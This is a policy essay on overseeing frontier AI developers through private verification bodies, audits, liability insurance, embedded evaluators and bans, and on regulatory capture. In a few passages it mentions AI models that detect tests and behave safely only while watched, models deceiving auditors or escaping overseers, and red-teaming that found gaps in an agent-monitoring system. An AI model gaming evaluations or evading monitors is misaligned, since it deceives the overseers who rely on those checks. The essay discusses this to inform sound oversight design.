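Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier AI, so some scholars would let private organisations do the judging. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this idea "regulatory markets". She set it out for AI in a 2023 paper with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Because the regulators would compete for clients, they would have a reason to find better and cheaper methods.

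Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who criticised the administration's refusals, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. He calls it private governance and compares it to bank supervision. A developer certified by a licensed private body would get some protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). The private bodies are now usually called independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

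Competition could also make the private regulators worse. Suppose one IVO wants three months to test a new model and another will approve it in two weeks. If both approvals have the same legal effect, a developer in a hurry will choose the second. Hadfield's answer is that the government would take away the licence of a private regulator that failed to achieve the required outcome. That would work well for road deaths, which officials can count. But for catastrophes that have never happened, officials would have to examine the IVOs' methods and recheck some of their conclusions. The government would need experts for this, though perhaps fewer than if it judged every plan itself.

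Fathom's supporters see IVOs as testers of AI products, not just auditors of companies' promises. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article in the Washington Examiner, describes their work as an "independent crash test of the products themselves". The comparison fits some dangers better than others. Biologists can attack a model's safeguards much as engineers crash a car. But a model that can detect a test may behave safely just for the test, like Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted.

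### Who would choose, pay and discipline the evaluator

The laws and proposals of 2026 give private evaluators different jobs. AB 1405 and SB 813 are California laws, and the FRONTIER Act is a federal bill.

| | **Illinois SB 315** | **AB 1405** | **SB 813** | **FRONTIER Act, largest developers** | **Anthropic's June 2026 proposal** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the evaluator** | The developer | The client | The client, if it wants an assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, though an agency could assign one at random |
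| **Who pays** | The developer, but not according to the result | The client | The client, but not according to the result | The developer | The developer, a common industry fund or the government |
| **What the evaluator may see** | All materials reasonably necessary | What the client allows; the report must list gaps | What the client allows | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The unredacted risk report and the most capable models |
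| **Adequacy check** | No | No | Possible, but with no state standard | Yes, at least every six months | Yes |
| **Who sees the result** | State officials; the public gets a summary | The client | The client; the state gets a report on the IVO's methods and funding | The Commerce Department and the developer together; the public gets a redacted copy | The public |
| **Who disciplines the evaluator** | No licensing body | A state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants | A state agency | The Commerce Department | An agency, through ratings or possibly licences |

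The Illinois audit is the only one of these that a frontier developer will definitely have to undergo. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the auditor must be competent, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

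An auditor with access to internal records should catch broken promises that a watchdog would miss, but would find little to report if the developer had followed a vague plan. Yearly audits may also make developers even warier of making precise promises.

### California's register and its voluntary assessments

California has created rules for AI auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Starting in January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must be on a state register, according to the text of the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must tell clients what they could not examine, keep their evidence for ten years and let their employees report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, but must first give it a chance to fix the violation.

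Legislators weakened one of the rules on auditor independence. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the client a few days later. The study of patent examiners in an earlier section suggests this is a real weakness.

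California has a separate rule for accountants, under which a licensed accounting firm that follows its profession's standards counts as meeting the state's requirements for independence and competence. This is partly sensible because accountants, unlike AI evaluators, already have a body that can discipline them. But the rule also makes it likely that accounting firms will do much of the auditing, and they are better prepared to check records than to judge whether a model could escape its overseers.

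Descriptions of SB 813 differ because the bill changed so much. An early version would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. The Institute for Law & AI wrote in August 2026 that this version had failed. By July the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write safety standards, including one for judging whether a company's measures against risk are adequate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have all the expertise the commission would need.

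Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 without the liability shield or the commission. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI model, employ people with enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. But no developer has to hire an IVO, and the law sets no level of safety for IVOs to judge against. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

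A developer might still want an assessment to show customers or a court. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm, but it does not settle the case. That seems a good compromise, because a careful developer gets some credit and an injured person can still argue that the audit was poor. Connecticut has gone a little further with a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

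### The federal bill's adequacy check

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would require both kinds of check. A developer that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly compliance audit. One that spent at least $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether its plan, monitoring and safeguards were adequate.

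Much of the bill fits the evidence from Gujarat, where independent rechecks helped make pollution auditors honest. The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not formally edit it first. The department could order a back-check, in which another assessment tries to reproduce the IVO's findings. A developer that shut its IVO out could be fined up to $1 million a day. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model.

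The bill is less clear about what happens when a plan is inadequate but disaster isn't imminent. The developer would have to describe what it was doing about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The penalties in this part of the bill cover blocking or misreporting an assessment, but not failing one. A developer could therefore publish an unfavorable assessment and carry on, though customers, investors and prosecutors would be able to read it.

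The standard is also hard to apply. A plan would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking both probability and size into account. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. At a 2% chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $20 billion and the model passes. At 20%, the expected harm is $200 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell 2% from 20% for loss of control, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions.

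By September 2026 the bill had gone no further than two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If it passed, one clause would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Whether this would be an improvement depends largely on how well the Commerce Department chose and supervised the IVOs.

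### Hiring your own referee

The Institute for Law & AI thinks IVO schemes have a basic design flaw, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Experience with pollution auditors and bond-rating agencies suggests the worry is justified. These laws ban developers from tying an IVO's pay to its findings, but the main problem remains, because a developer can still decline to renew the contract of an IVO that reports bad news.

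Financial auditors can fail badly even when they have a great deal to lose. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron, and $27 million for other work. It approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and after Enron collapsed, Andersen lost its clients and went out of business too. The firm's losses were many times larger than the fees, but they fell on the whole firm, while the partners who handled Enron depended heavily on that one client.

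The FRONTIER Act would punish a lenient IVO mainly by taking away its licence. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill would also make licensed IVOs almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

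The earlier formula for an auditor's honesty, q × L > F, shows what this combination does. Suppose an IVO has n clients that all pay the same fee, F. If it reports a fault, it loses one client. If it hides the fault and somebody exposes it, it loses its licence and all n clients, so L is n × F. The condition becomes

q > 1/n

where q is the chance of exposure. An IVO with four clients has a financial reason to be honest if that chance is above 25%. With two clients the figure is 50%, and with only one client honesty never pays. Few developers would be large enough to need an IVO, so most IVOs would have few clients, and the chance of exposure would have to be high. The formula is also too kind in one respect, because other developers might avoid an IVO known for reporting faults.

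Removing the immunity would increase L, but perhaps not by much. A nonprofit with a budget of a few million dollars couldn't pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe, and might refuse the work if it could be sued for one. Reducing F makes more sense.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that a common industry fund or the government could pay evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on any one developer. The company also warns about "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, an agency could rate evaluators on the quality of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Former evaluators might also have to wait before joining a developer.

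Of all the proposals, these most closely match the Gujarat reforms, and notably they come from a company that would be evaluated. But Anthropic offers them only as options. It firmly recommends that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company, which would still let developers choose their own evaluators. A legislature could therefore follow that recommendation without adopting the fund or the random assignment.

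### A profession that hardly exists

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their description was fairly accurate.

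The organisations that exist are small. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent audits. Fortune reported in January 2026 that it had raised $7.5 million towards the $13 million it needed to pay 14 staff and cover two years of operations. Tech Policy Press warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. AVERI's own donors include employees of frontier developers and a company that sells AI insurance. Brundage said the employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

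How serious the shortage is depends on what auditors have to do. Suppose six developers each need a yearly compliance audit that takes ten people two months. Together, the audits would occupy ten people for a year, and big accounting firms could supply many of them. Checking whether a safety plan is adequate takes people who can attack a model's safeguards or work out whether the model is hiding something, and the developers want to hire the same people.

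People also need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, has listed what an auditing profession would need, including regular tests of competence, public registers and published disciplinary decisions. AB 1405 supplies the register. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board the United States created after Enron collapsed to inspect financial auditors.

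### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also address a more basic problem, which is that the word "audit" can describe almost anything from reading a few documents to months of investigation. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, that tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions:

- AAL-1 is roughly the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
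- AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a look at the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 would leave the auditor taking still less on trust. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would allow the auditor to rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

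Suppose a developer tells an auditor that its monitors cover every internal use of a model. At a low level of assurance, the auditor might read a description of the monitors and test a version the company supplied. At a higher level, the auditor would want to interview the engineers, inspect the systems and look for uses of the model that the company had not mentioned. Both auditors might report that they found no problem, but readers could tell from the level of assurance how thoroughly each had looked.

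The levels indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. The levels also concern deception by the company rather than by the model. An auditor who could prove that every employee was telling the truth might still not know whether the model was deceiving them.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, decision-making and internal use of models. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. Otherwise, a yearly report like the one Illinois requires could describe a model the company replaced months ago.

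Their proposal has influential supporters, but some of them would benefit from it. Its many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. They know more than almost anyone about what audits require, but a law mandating more audits would bring their organisations more work.

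### Making insurers pay for mistakes

The Institute for Law & AI would replace hired auditors with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay some of the resulting claims. One precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, when steam boilers often exploded. It sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured.

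An insurer could reward a good safety plan with a lower premium, but the discount matters only if the law requires a lot of cover. Suppose a developer with an empty plan has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a real plan would halve it. With $1 billion of cover, the insurer's expected claims fall from $10 million a year to $5 million, so it can offer a discount of at most about $5 million. In the earlier example, a real plan cost an extra $20 million. If the developer had to spend that every year, it would need $4 billion of cover before the discount paid for the plan.

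An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that had no real plan, and if insurance were compulsory, a refusal would keep the developer out of the market. But insurers make money by pricing risks as well as reducing them. An insurer that charged the developer with the empty plan $15 million would still expect to make $5 million before its other costs, so it might cover the developer anyway.

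Insurance also disciplines developers only if courts hold them responsible, because a liability insurer pays only what its client owes. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon and the court blamed only the terrorist, the developer's insurer would lose nothing and have no reason to care about the model's safeguards. The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes would weaken this discipline, although developers might not volunteer for certification without that protection. Anthropic recommends that complying with a federal safety law not by itself protect a developer from liability.

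Insurers then need to estimate how often claims will occur. They can price car insurance because millions of drivers have accidents every year, but no frontier model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe. If one insurer thinks the yearly chance is 0.1% and another thinks it is 2%, their fair prices for $1 billion of cover are $1 million and $20 million. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one where pilots report near misses, and says its other recommendations depend on this database. It would help insurers more with common accidents than with rare disasters, though reports of models escaping their controls would be a useful warning.

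An Institute for Law & AI blog post reports that some major insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies, while start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo try to fill the gap. The writer works for another such start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has a reason to be hopeful about the market. A start-up may have too little capital to pay for a catastrophe, in which case its promise to pay gives it little reason to be careful.

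An insurer that has promised to pay up to $1 billion loses the same amount whether its client causes $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. It would sensibly concentrate on preventing smaller accidents, because they are probably more common. Some of that work would also help prevent larger disasters, since weak security and poor monitoring could contribute to both. But if a disaster killed most of humanity, no insurer would be left to pay claims, and no payment could compensate for the loss.

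The United States faced a milder version of this problem with nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for each reactor, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million from the government and limited the industry's liability. CSIS recommends preparing a similar backstop for AI. This might make cover available, but insurers gain less from preventing a loss when taxpayers bear more of it.

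Insurers would still need experts. An August 2026 opinion article in Fortune argued that insurers find it hard to cover catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outside assessments. Insurance and independent evaluation therefore work better together than as alternatives. If an insurer chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would be working for a company that loses money when a developer is wrongly judged safe. The insurer might still go easy on a developer to keep its business, but unlike an auditor, it would be risking its own capital. This arrangement seems promising for accidents that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less so for extreme catastrophes.

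### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have arranged outside evaluation without waiting for a law to require it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access close to that of its own employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

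| | **Anthropic** | **OpenAI** |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has access** | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| **What they can examine** | Much of what an employee can | Topics within an agreed scope |
| **Can the company stop a report?** | No, it has no veto | The organisations publish independently |
| **What else can it do?** | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

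Both arrangements let evaluators see much more than a reader of a published safety plan can. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents, which shows that evaluators with deep access can find and publish problems.

The terms for delaying and redacting an evaluator's report could matter a great deal. A short delay is harmless if it gives a company time to fix a security hole, but a report published after a model is released comes too late to affect the release. A redaction can protect a trade secret, or it can remove the one detail that makes a finding alarming. Evaluators have some protection against this if they can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. Anthropic's policy proposal would have evaluators comment on whether a company's redactions were appropriate.

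Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both can ask questions as problems arise, without waiting for a yearly visit. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes them can't send them away. METR has traditionally relied on donations rather than fees from AI companies, which removes one reason to be lenient. It still depends on the companies for access, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so METR has a privileged position to lose.

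Companies can change voluntary arrangements quickly. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic made four revisions to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains its rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but the company needed no one's permission to make them. A law could guarantee access without naming METR or any other evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for the largest developers. If six developers each had six embedded evaluators, the field would need 36, plus others to recheck their work.

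## Can capture be avoided in rules for frontier AI?

Capture probably can't be avoided completely, but lawmakers can make it harder, and a rule that companies have weakened may still be better than none. People who expect AI companies to bend safety rules disagree sharply about what to do. Some want governments to regulate as little as possible. Others would regulate anyway because they fear uncontrolled AI more than bad rules, and others would try to design institutions that resist pressure. There is also a case for simple bans, on the theory that they give lobbyists fewer details to influence.

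### Regulate little

Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) uses this point to argue against regulation in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He thinks governments care more about military competition and pleasing small, well-organised groups. For example, they regulated nuclear technology strictly, and civilian nuclear power stagnated while they raced each other to build nuclear weapons. He expects AI rules to likewise slow useful products and leave military AI alone.

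Tabarrok accepts that a determined campaign can sometimes make a government act against its usual incentives, but he worries about what happens to the law afterwards. The American environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Tabarrok says that oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, so a law meant to protect the environment now slows the shift to clean energy.

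The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tells four short stories about such failures in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*:

- A safety researcher worries about a new model's dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her work on how well it recognises faces with tattoos and piercings, because the regulator checks that.
- Officials approve large computing requests from defence contractors, whose needs fit the forms, and keep refusing a small team that wants to study how models work.
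- The United States bans advanced AI, researchers move abroad, and within four years the danger returns in countries that care less about safety.
- A licensing law for large models wipes out the useful ones that anyone could download, and the biggest companies' profits double.

The last story is close to Stigler's idea of capture, in which big firms profit from rules that shut out small ones. In the story about faces, the rule is out of date, but nobody has captured anything. 1a3orn expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes, but does not predict these exact events.

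Dean Ball worries that groups other than AI companies could put pressure on regulators. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written during the debate over SB 1047, he imagines an official at the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division. No catastrophe occurs, and the official has little to do except file safety documents. Then parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and the teachers' unions want the government to act. The official's agency is the one that understands these models, and its budget depends on politicians who listen to the unions. So the agency rereads a developer's safety documents, decides they are inadequate, and goes to court. Legislators reward it with more staff and wider powers.

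Sincere advocates can also help self-interested companies without meaning to. R Street, a free-market think tank, calls AI safety advocates the "Baptists" in an old theory of regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. In AI, the bootleggers would be large companies that gain from rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

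The state safety laws passed since then don't look much like these predictions. Legislators deleted the Frontier Model Division, SB 53 exempts small developers from its main duties, and the companies mostly lobbied for weaker rules. The fear of arbitrary officials looked better founded in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration held back new models without publishing a standard, but no state safety law caused that. NEPA is also a selective example. The same movement won the Clean Air Act, and *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that regulation has cleaned the air and water and made food, bank deposits and roads safer.

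A commenter on Tabarrok's post asked why someone who distrusts governments because they ignore everything after the next election would trust companies that care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners do think ahead, because the future affects what their property is worth today. A farmer about to retire doesn't ruin the soil, because that would lower the farm's price.

But the price of a farm reflects damage to that farm, not to its neighbours. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe that would do $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion. The owners can lose at most the $500 billion the company is worth, so their expected loss is $5 billion, or 1% of the expected damage. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways, but he doubts that governments would improve them.

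### Regulate anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, found Tabarrok's post frustrating. He replied that supporters of regulation already knew it "often sucks or misfires", but thought a world with no rules for advanced AI was in even more danger. He compared regulating to operating on a patient who would probably die without surgery. He recalled describing capture as the most likely outcome himself, and seriously questioning whether his work was helping.

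Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, complained that people who wanted regulation to prevent a catastrophe had hardly written about how capture might make one more likely. A commenter answered that nearly everyone they regularly talked to in AI policy had considered the danger. Ngo replied that he meant papers, talks or at least blog posts, not a little brainstorming. He also distrusted arguments for desperate measures, and quoted the researcher Scott Garrabrant's argument that if the pessimists are right, humanity probably loses anyway, so they should take care not to spoil its chances in the case where they are wrong.

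Ngo thought very strict rules could cause a catastrophe, either by enabling a totalitarian government or by giving control of AI to officials who were worse than companies at making it safe. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous AI is without rules. Suppose a good rule would remove a quarter of the danger, while a captured rule would remove none and add five percentage points to it.

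Two people can agree about capture and still disagree about regulation if they differ on the chance of catastrophe. In an invented example, someone who puts that chance at 80% expects a good rule to cut it by 20 points, and should support the rule unless the chance of capture is above 80%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% expects a cut of only 2.5 points, and should oppose the rule if the chance of capture is above one in three.

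Kokotajlo wanted more regulation of only some kinds. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do. He also wanted them to publish a document saying what goals and limits each AI was supposed to have, and why anyone should believe it had them. If a company's best argument was that nobody had yet seen its model deceive anyone, the public could then see how weak that argument was. SB 53 provides only some of this transparency, because developers can redact their plans and legislators dropped the duty to publish assessments of the risks from internal use.

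Ngo's complaint is less true now. Wei and colleagues published their interviews later that year. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, that under certain conditions people should expect harmful capture of AI safety rules. He considers several reasons for optimism and finds none decisive, but suggests ways to make capture less likely or less severe.

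AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* describes 27 patterns of industry influence and identifies 249 cases in 100 articles. The researchers chose articles published around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, when lobbying was especially likely to be in the news. A case can also fit a pattern even if it changed no rule. The total is therefore good evidence that companies often try to influence AI policy, but only weak evidence of how often they succeed.

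### Design rules that resist pressure

A captured rule is still worth having if its remaining benefits exceed its costs. Suppose a rule would bring $10 billion in benefits at a cost of $4 billion, and industry influence removes $3 billion of the benefits. The public is still $3 billion better off, so the rule is worth repairing. If influence removed $7 billion, the public would be $1 billion worse off, and legislators should repeal the rule unless they could fix it. A rule against a very large danger can therefore lose most of its value to lobbying and still be worth keeping, but even a small concession can make a rule harmful if its benefits barely exceeded its costs.

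In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that the second situation, which they call strong capture, is quite rare, partly because closer study has weakened some famous examples. Scholars commonly said that established radio stations had quietly persuaded American regulators not to open new frequencies in 1927. Moss and a co-author found no evidence that the stations had tried to, and listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision. Christopher Carrigan, another contributor, studied the Minerals Management Service, which approved BP's spill plan, and found that pressure to favour the oil industry also came from voters and from legislators who had given the agency conflicting aims.

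A Brookings review of the book calls capture "a rather undisciplined political idea", and these cases help explain why. But a ProMarket article notes that capture is hard to measure, so a lack of proven cases doesn't show that strong capture is rare.

Some remedies for capture also make regulation worse. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on an earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies tended to be more cooperative when they regulated a few companies in one industry, when the same inspectors kept dealing with the same companies, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Those conditions build trust, which might lead a company to admit a problem early, but they also make corrupt deals between inspectors and companies easier. Frontier AI has few companies and few experts, so both effects are likely. Agencies can reduce corruption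 by rotating inspectors or giving them a strict rulebook, but this also removes much of the cooperation.

Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the cooperation between regulator and company but add a public-interest group to watch it, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to go to court. By 1992 most Australian states were giving elected union safety representatives roughly this role. A representative could accompany the inspector, read the report, and take enforcement action if the inspector didn't. Since a company might capture the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete to replace it.

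Under such a law, the Midas Project could have read OpenAI's unredacted plan and taken its February 2026 complaint to court without waiting for California's attorney general. But it would have needed experts to make good use of that access. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that tripartism fails if the weaker party has no power or information, and suggest that governments pay for that party's technical advisers. AI developers would object, with some justification, to showing an advocacy group how they protect their model weights.

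Critics doubt that outside groups can do this job. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a reply to the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. Anthropic, an AI developer, already helps fund Public First Action, which advocates for AI safety. The law review article *Empowering Stakeholders* finds that a formal role for outside groups can work, but only on local issues, among groups willing to cooperate, and with a way to exclude fringe groups that want the process to fail. Frontier AI is not a local issue, and some of the groups involved think nobody should be building it.

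Wei and colleagues focus on making officials and researchers less dependent on the industry. They recommend more money for technical expertise in government, computing power for academics, independent funding for universities and think tanks, and ethics offices that know enough about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest. They would also bring in outside groups before anyone drafts a bill, while the basic approach is still undecided. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough, and many saw no good remedy for cultural capture.

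A more traditional remedy is to split power between two agencies, so that a company has to win over both. Moss and Carpenter warn that this could backfire in complex industries such as finance. Nolan McCarty argues in a chapter that even honest officials regulating such industries may end up favouring companies because they need the companies' information. Two agencies would each have fewer experts and might depend on the industry even more. Because AI specialists are so scarce, one well-staffed agency is probably safer than two understaffed ones.

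### Would a simple ban be harder to capture?

A company can escape a ban on training very large models only by changing the law or breaking it, whereas it may need only a sympathetic official to get a lenient reading of "acceptable risk". This is why a pause in AI development appeals to Kokotajlo, who called it harder to capture than "something more nuanced". He feared that rules based on tests and safeguards would lead to a "selective pause" that spared the big companies that most needed to stop. The forum post *Reverse Regulatory Capture* similarly argues that broad standards give companies more room for informal influence than fixed rules do, because standards leave more to the regulator's discretion.

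However, a ban needs a definition, and a simple definition goes out of date. Suppose a law bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that needs slightly more than 10²⁶ operations today will need about an eighth of that in two years, and the ban won't stop it. Legislators could let officials lower the limit, but then somebody has to judge where the limit should be. (Ball objected to a power of this kind in SB 1047, because officials could use it to bring more and more models under their control.)

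A developer could also modify an existing model without starting a large new training run. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that further training, or new software built around a model, can change how dangerous it is. That makes it hard to say what counts as a new model.

Exemptions are probably the easiest way to weaken a ban. A government would want one for its armed forces, if Tabarrok is right, and companies could ask for others to cover medicine or safety research. Journalists and competitors can find an exemption that is written into a law, though. Late amendments to SB 53 raised its revenue threshold, so lobbying may be able to change even a plain number, but that change was public.

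Enforcing a ban on large training runs takes less judgement than assessing a safety plan. Carpenter and Ezell note that the largest runs use so much equipment and electricity that governments or computing companies may be able to detect them. But even if a ban avoided capture at home, it could still fail, because smaller runs would be harder to find and the work might move to another country, as in 1a3orn's story.

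A pause also has to end. If it ends on a fixed date, developers can wait for that date. If it lasts until advanced AI is safe, somebody has to decide when it is safe. That decision would be an adequacy check, and influencing it would be very valuable.

Companies may not need to capture a ban if they can block it. Kokotajlo did not expect a pause, because "the corporations are too powerful", although he thought a one-year pause at the right moment would improve humanity's chances by at least ten percentage points. In New York, the governor's rewrite removed a ban on releasing dangerous models, though that ban was not a simple one, because someone had to judge which risks were unreasonable.

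### Approval before release

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the results of its trials. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. The regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether to veto the product.

A regulator's power to veto a product gives the company a reason to supply good evidence. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model without approval, so an official who doesn't understand its plan, or doesn't object, has no effect on the release. Under approval regulation, an official who does nothing keeps the product off the market, so the company has to make the case for it. The regulator probably wants more proof than the company would, so the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. If it has other products on the way, it also wants to keep the regulator's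 trust.

Much of this leverage disappears after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. An AI regulator could have the same trouble if it approved a model on the promise of better monitoring later.

A veto also gives companies a reason to capture the official who holds it, as Laffont and Tirole's model would predict. If a new AI model would earn $1 billion a month before competitors caught up, approval three months sooner would be worth $3 billion to its developer. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a company could be "above water or underwater" depending on how an agency interpreted one line of law. The interviewee expected such high stakes to increase revolving-door hiring, perhaps to the scale seen in the defence industry.

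The FDA's record suggests that a valuable veto need not lead to strong capture. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later helped lead the California Report, argued that the FDA and two other health agencies had kept some independence from the industries they regulate, partly because they had built up their own scientific expertise. An AI agency that had to borrow its experts from developers would lack that protection.

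Drug regulators also have advantages that AI regulators lack. A drug is a particular molecule, and researchers can count its side effects across thousands of patients. Doctors know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. Nobody has a comparable list for advanced AI, let alone reliable probabilities for each harm. Carpenter and Ezell point to a similar failure in finance, where regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

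Staffing also differs, since American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet, although better tests and experience with lighter rules could help create them.

The main kinds of rule differ in what officials must judge and how easily outsiders could notice that a company had weakened them.

| **Kind of rule** | **What officials have to judge** | **How a company could weaken it** | **Would outsiders notice?** |
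|---|---|---|---|
| **A safety plan the company writes, as in SB 53** | Whether the company kept its promises | Promise less | Yes, if they compare versions of the plan |
| **Approval before release** | Whether the evidence shows that the model is safe enough | Persuade officials to accept weaker evidence | Only if the agency publishes its reasons and the evidence |
| **A ban above a computing threshold** | Whether a training run crossed the threshold | Get an exemption or a higher threshold | Usually, because the text of the law changes |

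### Is a captured rule worse than none?

The answer probably depends on the kind of rule. If companies weaken a duty to publish safety plans, the public gets less information than it should, but usually more than it would have had without the law. A captured licensing system could do real damage by keeping out safer competitors while the favoured companies carried on. 1a3orn's warnings are therefore more convincing against licences than against disclosure rules.

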